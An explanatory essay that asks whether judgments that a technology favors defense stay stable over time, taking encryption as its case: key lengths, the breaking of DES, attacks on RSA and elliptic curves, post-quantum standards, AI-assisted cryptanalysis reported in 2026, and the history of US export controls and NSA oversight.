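# How stable are judgments that a technology is defense-dominant?

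## What does it mean to call a technology defense-dominant?

A technology is defense-dominant when it makes protecting something cheaper or easier than attacking it. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars ask whether the weapons of a period favor the invading state or the defending one. Writers on technological risk have since borrowed it to argue that governments, funders and engineers should speed up technologies that protect people and slow down those that harm them. That policy only works if people can tell the two kinds apart, preferably before the technologies are built.

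Cryptography, the craft of keeping information secret and proving where it came from, is a good test of whether anyone can tell if a technology is defense-dominant. Over its history, governments have treated much the same mathematics as a weapon, as a basic protection for banks and citizens, and as a way to hide from the police. Funders now face a similar problem in classifying AI safety research.

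### A ratio of costs

The offense-defense balance is the cost of attacking something relative to the cost of protecting it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) define it for land war as the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $100 million and the attacker would have to spend $300 million to break through, the balance is 3. A higher number favors the defender. Glaser and Kaufmann were answering critics who said that offense-defense theory had no agreed definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it anyway. They thought the critics exaggerated the difficulty, but accepted that their own approach might draw new criticism.

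A front-door lock can be defense-dominant even if a burglar can still beat it. Suppose the lock costs $50 to fit, and a burglar's tools, effort and risk of arrest come to $10 when the door is unlocked and $250 when it is locked. The lock is defense-dominant because the owner's $50 adds $240 to the cost of a break-in. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen grants that the locks on his own house would not stop a determined burglar, but he values them as a partial solution.

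Even this simple calculation depends on the setting. Much of the burglar's $250 comes from the risk of arrest, so the same lock favors the defender less in a town without police. The balance can also shift as both sides spend more, an effect that *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* models for invasions and cyberattacks.

The ratio also requires an attacker, and a fire code has none. Nielsen offers flame-retardant building materials as a clear example of a technology that lowers risk, and it is clear partly because fires do not adapt to building codes. Most of the trouble with the label "defense-dominant" starts when burglars, armies or hackers change tactics in response to a defense.

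### Why people act on the label

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the policy of differential technological development in 2002. In the passage that Nielsen reproduces, it means trying to hold back dangerous technologies and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards other technologies create. Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, and that for some technologies, such as tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore argued that defenses against such robots should be in place before many independent powers can build them, and that vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors should be developed ahead of the means of biological attack.

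Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for the people who fund and regulate research: delay risk-increasing technologies and advance risk-reducing ones. They divide the risk-reducing ones into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A co-author, Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter, supplies examples. Safety technologies modify the risky thing itself, like the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Defensive technologies leave the risky thing as it is and reduce the damage, like seat belts in cars. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels. (Sandberg also lists crumple zones as defensive, although a crumple zone looks a lot like a modification of the car. The borders blur quickly.)

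Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach is useful in practice only if people can anticipate or identify what a technology will do and can also change when it arrives. They find that both are "sometimes viable", but don't specify how often in their summary. In the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), they repeat the condition and the finding under a new name for the policy, and the summary again leaves the frequency unspecified.

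The best-known popular version of the idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that the direction of technology matters as well as the amount, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right direction. He called his program d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) summarized the program as building technologies that shift the balance toward defense without giving more power to central authorities. Safety is part of the appeal for him, but he also thinks that free and decentralized government does best where defense is easy. His favorite example is Switzerland, which is protected by its mountains.

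Buterin sorts defensive technologies by whether they deal in atoms or bits. He divides the atoms group by scale, with infrastructure that lets people live without long supply chains at the large scale and vaccines and air filters at the small scale. He divides the bits group by how hard it is to agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers cases where everybody agrees, such as a hacker breaking into someone's digital wallet, and info defense covers cases where people disagree, such as disputes over misinformation. He puts cryptography under cyber defense, but that category fits poorly when a detective with a warrant is trying to read a suspect's messages, because people may disagree about whether the detective is an attacker.

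Buterin admits that any such sorting will have flaws. He writes that nuclear weapons favor offense while nuclear power is neutral, and that a technology may play different roles over different time horizons. He compares "defense" to "freedom", a word people find useful even though they disagree about borderline cases. That is a fair reply about political vocabulary, but it helps less when a funder has to decide on a borderline proposal.

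The label already influences funding. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a 2021 cryptocurrency windfall, pays for vaccines, air-quality monitoring and research on germ-killing ultraviolet light. The startup incubator Entrepreneur First has run a programme called "def/acc", which 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, advertised on its podcast. Nielsen observes that funders increasingly decide on this basis and worries that they may create more problems than they solve. In December 2026 Buterin was still arguing for distributed defenses against advanced AI, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*.

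Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defense will be enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to build the capacity to halt advanced AI development. They argue that a strategy of defense alone needs protective technologies that arrive quickly and work in every domain that matters. Advanced AI would eventually spread to people whom no threat of retaliation deters, such as suicide terrorists, so defenders would have to block every weapon. A gap in one domain would defeat the strategy, and they expect one in biological weapons, which look much easier to use than to defend against. They grant that speeding up defenses might avert some risks.

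Buterin concedes that defensive solutions do not work in all domains, and in 2025 he discussed legal liability and a worldwide pause button for AI hardware as ways to buy time. The disagreement is mostly about how much to depend on defense. Both sides need the labels to be reliable, because pessimism about biology is also a judgment, made in advance, about whether a technology favors offense or defense.

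### Three claims in one label

Someone who calls a technology defensive may be making any of three claims. The technical claim is that, with the technology, protecting a given thing takes fewer resources than attacking it. Engineers can often check this, at least against the attacks they know. The claim about who gains is that the technology strengthens the people who deserve protection, which depends on who adopts it and on a moral view of them. The claim about overall risk is that spreading the technology reduces total harm once everyone has reacted to it. This is a forecast of behavior, so nobody can settle it by examining the technology.

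The term "dual-use" often muddles discussions of defense dominance. A dual-use technology serves both protective or civilian ends and harmful or military ones. Barnett and Scher apply the term to very capable AI, which would have great economic value and might also help people develop biological weapons. A technology can be both dual-use and defense-dominant. A good vault, for example, is equally hard to crack whether it holds a bank's gold or a smuggler's.

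The technical claim can be true while the claim about overall risk is false. Buterin remarks that nobody wants a world in which everyone has to wear literal body armor, and body armor provides an example. Suppose somebody invents a cheap bulletproof vest, and ammunition that pierces it costs far more than the vest does. The technical claim is then true, but both guards and robbers buy vests. Suppose also that before the vests, a city had 10 armed raids a year, and each raid killed on average 0.2 guards or robbers and 0.1 bystanders, so three people died each year. The vests halve deaths among guards and robbers to 0.1 per raid, while bystanders, who don't wear them, die at the old rate. Robbers now feel safer and attempt 30 raids a year, so at 0.2 deaths per raid, six people die each year.

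The vest works as its maker promised, but deaths double. They would have fallen if the number of raids had stayed below 15. Laboratory tests of the vest could not have shown the city which would happen, because the outcome depended on how robbers behaved.

Advocates of acceleration rely on different claims. Bostrom's definition is about overall risk, but he also wrote that developments which help offense and defense equally are neutral unless countries "we identify as responsible" make them, which adds a claim about who gains. Buterin tries to avoid claims about who gains, because he wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that the good guys are in charge. He is betting that if the technical claim holds when everyone has the technology, overall risk will fall. The bet looks excellent for air filters, since clean air in an attacker's house threatens nobody, but it fails for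 the vest.

The distinction also helps reconcile two judgments in Sandberg's chapter. He lists encryption among the technologies whose value is unsettled or deeply contested, but a few pages later he calls new encryption that can withstand quantum computers a clear example of differential technology development. They are compatible if they concern different claims. Almost everyone who already relies on encryption would lose if quantum computers broke it, so replacing it in time protects existing uses against a known attack. Whether the world is better off when everybody can keep secrets is a separate question about who gains and about overall risk.

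### Agreement between assessors and over time

A judgment that a technology is defense-dominant is stable if different assessors reach it and the same assessors reach it again later. Either kind of agreement can exist without the other. Ten reviewers might all call a technology defensive this year and offensive five years from now, or they might split five to five and hold those views for decades. Either result should trouble anyone about to speed up the technology, because nobody can un-invent it. A label may also change for good reason, such as when attackers find a cheaper method. The assessors have then made no mistake, but a funder who relied on the old label still faces the consequences of the change. A stable label can also be wrong, since a whole profession can share a mistake for a long time.

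Nielsen reports that some thoughtful, well-informed people have told him a technology is obviously defensive, while others have told him the same technology is obviously offensive. He therefore wants independent evaluators to revisit such judgments regularly. Sandberg is more hopeful. He writes that people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad, but less often about what makes things safer.

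Disagreement matters more when many funders act separately. Suppose that a technology is harmful on balance, and that each of ten funders, judging independently, has a one-in-ten chance of mistaking it for a protective one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Sandberg discusses this effect, known as the unilateralist's curse, and stresses that when a technology really is protective, a single funder who sees that is enough. Both points are correct, but which one applies depends on whether the technology is protective, and the funders disagree about that.

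### Encryption, export controls and AI safety technologies

Encryption turns a readable message into scrambled text that only the holder of a key can turn back. The key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. There are 2ⁿ possible keys of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In the oldest form of encryption, the sender and the recipient share one key, so they have to get it to each other without anybody copying it on the way. Public-key encryption removes that problem. Each person makes a linked pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anybody can scramble a message with the published key, but only the secret key can unscramble it. Public-key calculations are slow, so most systems use them only to agree on a shared key, then encrypt the conversation with that.

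With an ordinary email service, a message travels in scrambled form to the company's server, where the company can unscramble it. The company can therefore read it, and so can a thief who breaks into the server or a court that orders a copy. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to unscramble the message, so the company can't read it, and neither the thief nor the court can get a readable copy from the company.

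An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending an item, software or knowledge to foreigners. The government publishes a list of controlled goods, and officials consider the destination, the buyer and the likely use before they grant or refuse a licence. Emailing a computer program abroad can count as an export. About forty states coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and covers arms and dual-use goods, though each state writes and enforces its own law. Export controls rest on a claim about who gains, and Buterin objects to them for that reason in the case of AI hardware, writing that they carry a "we trust our side, but not the other side" philosophy.

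AI safety technologies are methods for making AI systems behave as intended or for limiting the damage when they do not. The central one is alignment, which Sandberg treats as a very clear case for acceleration because powerful AI looks disastrous without a way to ensure its safety. Others include interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output; safeguards against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its developer has tried to block; and techniques for verifying where powerful AI chips are and what they are running.

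How clear the case of alignment is depends partly on how the word is defined. An influential research agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, which Nielsen quotes, calls a smarter-than-human system aligned when it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". That definition makes alignment good for people, so the claim about who gains needs no further argument. A plainer definition is that alignment means making an AI system act on the intentions and values its developers choose. Who gains then depends on who the developers are and what they want.

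## Why does encryption favor the defender, and how secure is that advantage?

Encryption is probably the clearest example of a defense-dominant technology, because the attacker's work grows much faster than the defender's. Anyone who intercepts an encrypted message can try every possible key until one produces readable text. This method, called brute force, requires no understanding of the cipher. Jaques (2024), in a talk to cryptographic engineers, described it as "just guess and check."

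### What one more bit costs each side

Suppose an attacker can test a trillion (10¹²) keys a second. On average, the attacker has to try half the possible keys to find the right one, so an n-bit key lasts about 2ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ 10¹² seconds.

| Key length | Average search time |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | about half a second |
| 56 bits | about 10 hours |
| 57 bits | about 20 hours |
| 128 bits | about 5 × 10¹⁸ years |

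The United States long limited most exported software to 40-bit encryption keys. Even an attacker with computers a billion times faster would need about 5 billion years to break a 128-bit key.

A longer key adds very little work for the defender but greatly lengthens the attacker's search. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects most web traffic, comes in versions with 128-bit and 256-bit keys. The longer version puts each block of data through 14 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, so the defender does about 40 percent more computing. The attacker's search becomes 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) times longer, because each added bit doubles it. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio of attacking to defending costs was meant for land war, where adding one defending soldier does not double the cost of an invasion.

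Short keys, such as the 56-bit keys in the table, do fail. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with 56-bit keys, and banks came to rely on it. That same year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, demonstrated a machine that had cost less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the key to a challenge message in 56 hours, after trying roughly a quarter of the possibilities. The attack became affordable because computing had become cheaper, as Diffie and Hellman had warned it would, and required no new mathematics.

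The remedy was longer keys, but a longer key doesn't always add as much security as its length suggests. Encrypting a message twice with two different DES keys doubles the key length to 112 bits but adds only one bit of security. Brute force over all 112 bits would take about 80 trillion years at the rate above, but 1Password's *AES Encryption isn't Cracked* describes a much faster attack. An attacker who has one message in both readable and scrambled form can encrypt the readable version with every possible first key, decrypt the scrambled version with every possible second key, and look for a match between the two sets of results. That takes 2 × 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ steps, or about 40 hours, and more than 500,000 terabytes of storage. Engineers had to encrypt three times to get the strength of 112 bits.

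AES has lost very little security since it became the US standard in 2001. In 2011 three researchers found an attack up to five times faster than brute force. The Register (2011) called the cipher broken in its headline, using the word as cryptographers do, for any attack that beats trying every key. A fivefold gain shortens the effective key by a little over two bits, so a search that would take 5 × 10¹⁸ years would still take 10¹⁸. In the National Academies' *Cryptography and the Intelligence Community* (2022), a committee of experts judged that AES had a comfortable margin against every known family of attacks.

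In July 2026 one of Anthropic's AI models found a better attack on a version of AES-128 weakened to seven of its usual ten rounds. The attack still needs at least 2⁸⁹ steps, which would take about 20 million years at a trillion steps a second. In Live Science's *AI found a weakness*, Roberta Faux, head of cryptography at the security company Arqit, told readers they didn't need to change anything. She was more interested in the several thousand ciphers that no expert has ever had time to examine, which AI models could now analyze in bulk. People trust AES because decades of attacks have failed, so an equally long key doesn't justify the same trust in an obscure cipher.

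### Ways around the search

An attacker who faces 10¹⁸ years of searching for a key will look for an easier method. Spyware on a phone can copy a message before the phone encrypts it. A thief can take the key from a laptop, or pay an employee to hand it over. The difficulty of finding a key by searching also helps anyone who holds one, including a gang that encrypts a hospital's files and demands a ransom.

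Many keys are also much weaker than their length suggests. If software makes a key from a password of eight random lowercase letters, there are only 26⁸ possibilities, about 200 billion, which is fewer than for a 38-bit key. The attacker above could try them all in a fifth of a second unless the software deliberately slowed each guess. A programming mistake can also weaken keys without users noticing. Between 2006 and 2008, Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, shipped a faulty random number generator that had only 32,768 possible starting points. Users thought they had secure keys of 1,024 or 2,048 bits, but an attacker could list in advance every key that a given type of machine would produce.

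Sometimes the weakness is in the official standard. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) cites September 2013 news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, spent $250 million a year on making commercial systems exploitable, partly by influencing standards. One example in the reports was Dual EC, a random number generator that the US standards body NIST had approved. Whoever chose its two published constants could know a secret number linking them, and could use it to predict the generator's later output from a small sample of earlier output. The blog post *Dual_Ec_Drbg backdoor* includes working code for the attack.

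Attackers can also record encrypted traffic today and store it until they can read it. Switching to better encryption later doesn't protect those copies. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, turned this into a simple test. If the years the data must stay secret plus the years needed to replace the encryption exceed the years until attackers can break it, some of the data will become readable too soon. Suppose medical records must stay private for 10 years, a hospital needs 5 years to change its systems, and attackers will break the old encryption in 12. Records sent in the third, fourth and fifth years will become readable before their 10 years are up.

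How much this matters depends on whose secrets they are. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas he isn't worried about someone reading his Amazon purchase history in 75 years.

### Problems that people assume are hard

Public-key encryption has a less secure foundation than shared-key ciphers such as AES and DES. Its two keys are linked, so anyone could in principle work out the secret key from the published one. The encryption is secure only if that calculation takes too long to be practical.

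RSA, published in 1978, relies on multiplication being easier to do than to reverse. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but recovering 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes some searching, and with numbers hundreds of digits long it takes an enormous amount. Nobody has proved that this much searching is necessary. The National Academies committee explains that such proofs are rare in cryptography and that confidence usually comes from years of researchers failing to find a faster method.

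Each added bit in an RSA key less than doubles the attacker's work, because there are faster attacks than trying every key. The factoring record in 2020 was an 829-bit number, which took 2,700 core-years (the equivalent of one processor core running for 2,700 years). The committee estimated that a 1,024-bit number would take about 500,000 core-years. That is about 185 times the work for 195 more bits, or one doubling for about every 26 bits. RSA keys therefore have to be long. In *A riddle wrapped in a curve* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green puts the RSA equivalent of a 128-bit shared key at 3,072 bits.

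The record for factoring RSA numbers fell twice in September 2026. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3 with the company's Devin coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on September 19 with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. Weis said that many organizations with fleets of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. This resembles the breaking of DES more than a mathematical breakthrough. The committee had written four years earlier that large organizations had probably been able to factor 1,024-bit numbers since 2010, and that the main obstacle to a public demonstration was persuading someone to lend the hardware. Engineers were already moving to 2,048-bit keys for that reason.

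### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI overturned a much broader assumption about hard problems, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find values that satisfy every condition. Trying all the combinations takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods took fewer, but each one's work still multiplied by some fixed factor with each added variable, much as a brute-force search doubles with each added key bit. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this in the worst case.

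On October 26, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The notation 2^o(n) means that the factor by which each extra variable multiplies the running time shrinks toward 1 as the puzzles get bigger. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, and they lose that support.

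The refutation does not settle how secure the ciphers in use are. Factoring had a faster-than-exponential method long before October, and RSA's users coped by choosing longer keys. Five weeks after the refutation, the experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They still advised businesses to adopt newer algorithms quickly, for reasons that have more to do with elliptic curves and quantum computers.

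### Elliptic curves

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a large set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. A user picks a secret number n, adds a public point P to itself n times, and publishes the result. A computer can do this quickly even when n is a 256-bit number, but recovering n from the result appears to be very hard. Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz independently proposed using curves for encryption in the 1980s. According to Bernstein (2025), in *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?*, curves were attractive because researchers kept speeding up one family of attacks on the older public-key systems, and Miller argued that those attacks were unlikely to work on curves. A 256-bit curve therefore seemed to give the same protection as 3,072-bit RSA. Green warned that such small keys leave "no room for error", because even modest progress against the underlying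 problem would endanger the smallest curves first.

For years the main worry was sabotage. The standard NIST curves came from "seeds", long numbers that the NSA had supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. A public formula turned each seed into a curve. The NSA couldn't design a curve directly that way, but it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a flaw only it knew about, a possibility that seemed plausible after Dual EC.

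There was already a good argument against the theory that the NSA had chosen a weak curve. *Abandoning ECC* (Garret, 2015) quotes Green's summary of a calculation by Koblitz and Menezes. For the NSA to have found a weak 256-bit curve by trying seeds, about 2²⁰⁹ of the 2²⁵⁷ possible curves, or one in 2⁴⁸, would have to be weak. If weak curves were that common, replacing the NSA's curves with someone else's would do little to improve security, and people should give up elliptic curves altogether.

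In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its models had worked out, in under half an hour, where the seeds came from. They were the output of an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, though people had been searching for a joke phrase that an NSA employee remembered. This makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

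On December 2, 2026, the NSA (2026) urged operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to newer encryption. The NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, though the threat was not "immediate and widespread." The agencies didn't name the affected algorithms.

Experts tried to work them out from the list of algorithms the NSA wanted operators to look for. The list covered the common 256-bit curves but left out RSA and a larger curve called P-384. From this, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the list with less confidence. The agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the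 list might have left them out even without a new attack. Bellovin leaned toward Valsorda's view and took the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring.

Later statements favor Valsorda's reading. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography and that Anthropic had known of it since at least October.

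The origin of the curves may have mattered less than people thought. Many engineers had chosen Curve25519, one of the curves Valsorda suspects, partly because Daniel Bernstein designed it without the NSA's involvement. In 2022 the National Academies committee wrote that a better attack on elliptic curves would be more surprising than a better attack on factoring, because so little progress had been made against curves. If the reports are right, the attack on curves came first, and the experts misjudged which system was more exposed. The committee better anticipated the secrecy, warning that someone could exploit such an advance with little or no notice.

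### Quantum computers and the replacements

RSA and elliptic curves share another weakness. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described a method by which a large quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles or circuits, could solve both underlying problems quickly. Longer keys would help very little. No one knows when a large enough machine will be built. The National Academies committee estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 10 to 20 million physical qubits, the basic components of such a computer, when existing machines had fewer than a hundred. By 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, had reduced the estimate to under a million.

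The defenders began preparing early. Bellovin recounts that in 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves, and that in 2015 it told those who hadn't yet done so to save their money and wait for algorithms that could resist quantum computers. NIST chose some through an open process and released the first standards in 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the shortest step between two points in such a grid appears to be hard for any computer.

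That assumption is newer, and AI is testing it too. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a method by which a quantum computer could attack both standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an outside panel of cryptographers estimated the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which nobody could ever carry out. The panel expected researchers to improve the method but was unsure whether they could improve it enough to matter. It advised combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't break them all. Much of the web already does this. About 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, usually paired with an older algorithm.

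An AI-assisted attack in July 2026 roughly halved the bits of security in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, points out that nobody had deployed HAWK and that doubling its key size would in theory repair it, but this would reduce the efficiency that made the scheme attractive.

The deadlines for switching keep getting earlier. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that gives agencies until 2030 to protect key agreement in their most important systems, until 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 to finish. Google had already recommended 2029, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Valsorda puts key agreement first because attackers can already be recording that traffic, but he thinks signatures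 have become urgent too.

### Which parts have held

For shared-key ciphers, the technical claim that encryption favors the defender has been very stable. Breaking a well-studied cipher with a long key takes vastly more computation than using it, and 25 years of attacks on AES have barely narrowed that gap. DES failed because its key was too short, and critics had estimated the cost of exploiting this weakness two decades earlier. Longer keys fixed the problem with little extra computation.

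Experts still agree that public-key encryption favors the defender, but they have changed their minds about which version does. The NSA recommended elliptic curves over RSA in 2005 and now accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for people who can't move to lattice-based encryption quickly enough. Its advice could change again, because each recommendation depends on nobody having found a better attack yet. Defenders must also do more than use longer keys, because they have to replace an algorithm when it fails. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that some equipment keeps its original encryption for its whole working life. The NSA now wants buyers to insist on "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap algorithms quickly.

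A funder who paid for the move to elliptic curves in 2005 would have gotten about two decades of good protection and would now have to pay for another move. Messages that someone recorded during those years may still become readable.

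## Why did governments treat encryption as a weapon?

Governments treated encryption as a weapon because it protects secrets so well. An agency that reads foreign messages is the attacker, and its work gets harder whenever a foreign army or ministry adopts a strong cipher. For decades after the Second World War, the United States therefore kept ciphers on the same legal list as tanks, and anyone who wanted to sell a cipher abroad needed a licence from the State Department.

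### What the codebreakers stood to lose

In 1995, William Lowell, who ran the State Department's office for licensing arms exports, explained the reasoning in a sworn statement for a lawsuit (*Declaration of William J. Lowell*). He credited the Allied codebreakers who read German Enigma messages and Japanese messages in the Purple cipher during World War II with shortening the war and saving lives. He argued that if strong ciphers were freely available abroad, the United States would learn less about hostile forces and its own troops would be in more danger.

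American drone flights in the Vietnam War suggest how much encryption can help an army. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of NSA lectures that stayed secret until 2015, describes reconnaissance drones that cost about $500,000 each. By late 1966, only about half were returning from North Vietnam. Investigators suspected that the enemy was learning flight plans from a radio link, on which American crews discussed them days ahead in a weak code. Losses fell sharply the day after the Americans replaced the code with a pair of secure cipher machines. When losses rose again some months later, investigators concluded that the enemy was recognizing the call signs of the aircraft that launched the drones. New call signs helped for a few weeks, and encryption equipment on board solved the problem. Shootdowns fell from as many as two or three a week to one or two a year,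 though Boak concedes that more maneuverable drones and better radar jamming also helped.

The cipher machines were a serious setback for North Vietnam, although they couldn't hurt anybody. The United States had the same reason to worry about ciphers in the hands of governments whose messages it was reading.

American officials and their critics agreed that encryption makes it easier to protect a message than to read it without the key. Officials argued for controls because they expected the main beneficiaries abroad to be foreign armies, spies and, in later versions of the argument, terrorists and drug smugglers. The exemptions seem to reflect this concern. Lowell explained that the controls did not cover products that only proved who had sent a message or that nobody had altered it. The controls also exempted cash machines and other products limited to banking. Such products can use the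 same mathematics as a military cipher, but they do little to hide a foreign army's plans.

The munitions list covered more than weapons. It included radar and military body armor, and it put ciphers under "Auxiliary Military Equipment". Listing an item meant that officials wanted a say in who got it, and Lowell pointed out that they approved many of the exports they reviewed.

### Two lists and one adviser

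Under American export law, the State Department licensed munitions, and the Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods such as computers and civilian aircraft. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why it mattered which department's rules applied. Munitions exporters needed approval for each sale to a named customer, which could take weeks or months, but software companies that sold through shops often didn't know who their customers would be. Commerce also considered whether foreign suppliers would fill the gap if Americans could not sell. The munitions law had no such test, so officials could block a sale even if the buyer could easily get something similar elsewhere.

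Diffie and Landau criticize how long the controls lasted but think the original classification made sense. After the war, nearly all buyers of serious cipher equipment were governments. This changed as computers began to exchange payments and business records. Officials could not tell from a cipher itself whether it was military. Governments can separate hunting rifles from artillery by caliber, but a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

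*A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (National Research Council, 1996) reports that the NSA's advice to both departments carried great weight in licensing decisions. The NSA was the obvious adviser because few people outside it understood ciphers. But exports would hinder its own codebreaking, so it had reason to give less weight to the benefits for a foreign bank or an American software company. Exporters had little recourse, because Congress had barred the courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the munitions list.

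### The NSA and the professors

Until the 1970s the NSA hardly needed to control research on encryption, because so few people outside government did any. DES, the 56-bit encryption standard of 1977, helped to draw more outsiders into the field. The government meant it for its own unclassified data and encouraged companies to use it. IBM had designed the original cipher with a 128-bit key. Because the NSA had recommended changes to the design, critics suspected that it had weakened the cipher or hidden a back door in it. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely. The National Research Council notes that some of the NSA's suggestions seem to have made DES stronger against an attack that few outsiders then knew. The NSA had reasons to want DES both strong and weak, since American agencies would rely on it and foreigners might adopt it.

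Public-key cryptography was harder for the NSA to influence because it came from universities. In the late 1970s an NSA employee, acting unofficially, warned a professional society that a planned conference talk by Martin Hellman's group at Stanford could break the export laws. The regulations covered technical information as well as equipment, and a foreigner might be in the audience. Stanford's lawyers reviewed the issue, and the talk went ahead. The NSA also obtained a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but the government later lifted it.

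Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then took the unusual step of arguing his case in public. He worried that "the government has too little" power over private research on ciphers, while others thought it had too much (quoted in Foley 2019, *Regulating Contested Reality*). Diffie and Landau write that the government wanted power similar to what it had over nuclear weapons research, where the law treats certain information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private scientist, thinks of it.

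In 1980 the Justice Department concluded that the arms regulations were unconstitutional when applied to publications. A study group of more than twenty people from government, industry and universities then proposed, with one member disagreeing, that researchers voluntarily show their papers to the NSA before publishing them. By 1982 researchers had submitted 25 papers. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the NSA had asked for only a few changes and that the arrangement had apparently done no lasting harm to research.

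Federal agencies also fought over who would fund cryptography research. When Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant in 1980, the NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified research in the field, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies would keep funding the research.

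The NSA had lost control of ideas but could still restrict products through export licensing. That compromise depended on telling ideas from products, which is difficult with software. Programmers write source code, the readable text of a program, and another program translates it into instructions a computer can run. A programmer can therefore use the same source code to explain a cipher to a colleague and, once it is translated, to encrypt a message.

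### Zimmermann's program

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, in the early 1990s. It combined well-known methods and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies spread over the internet, and a federal grand jury in San Jose spent more than a year investigating before the case was dropped without explanation.

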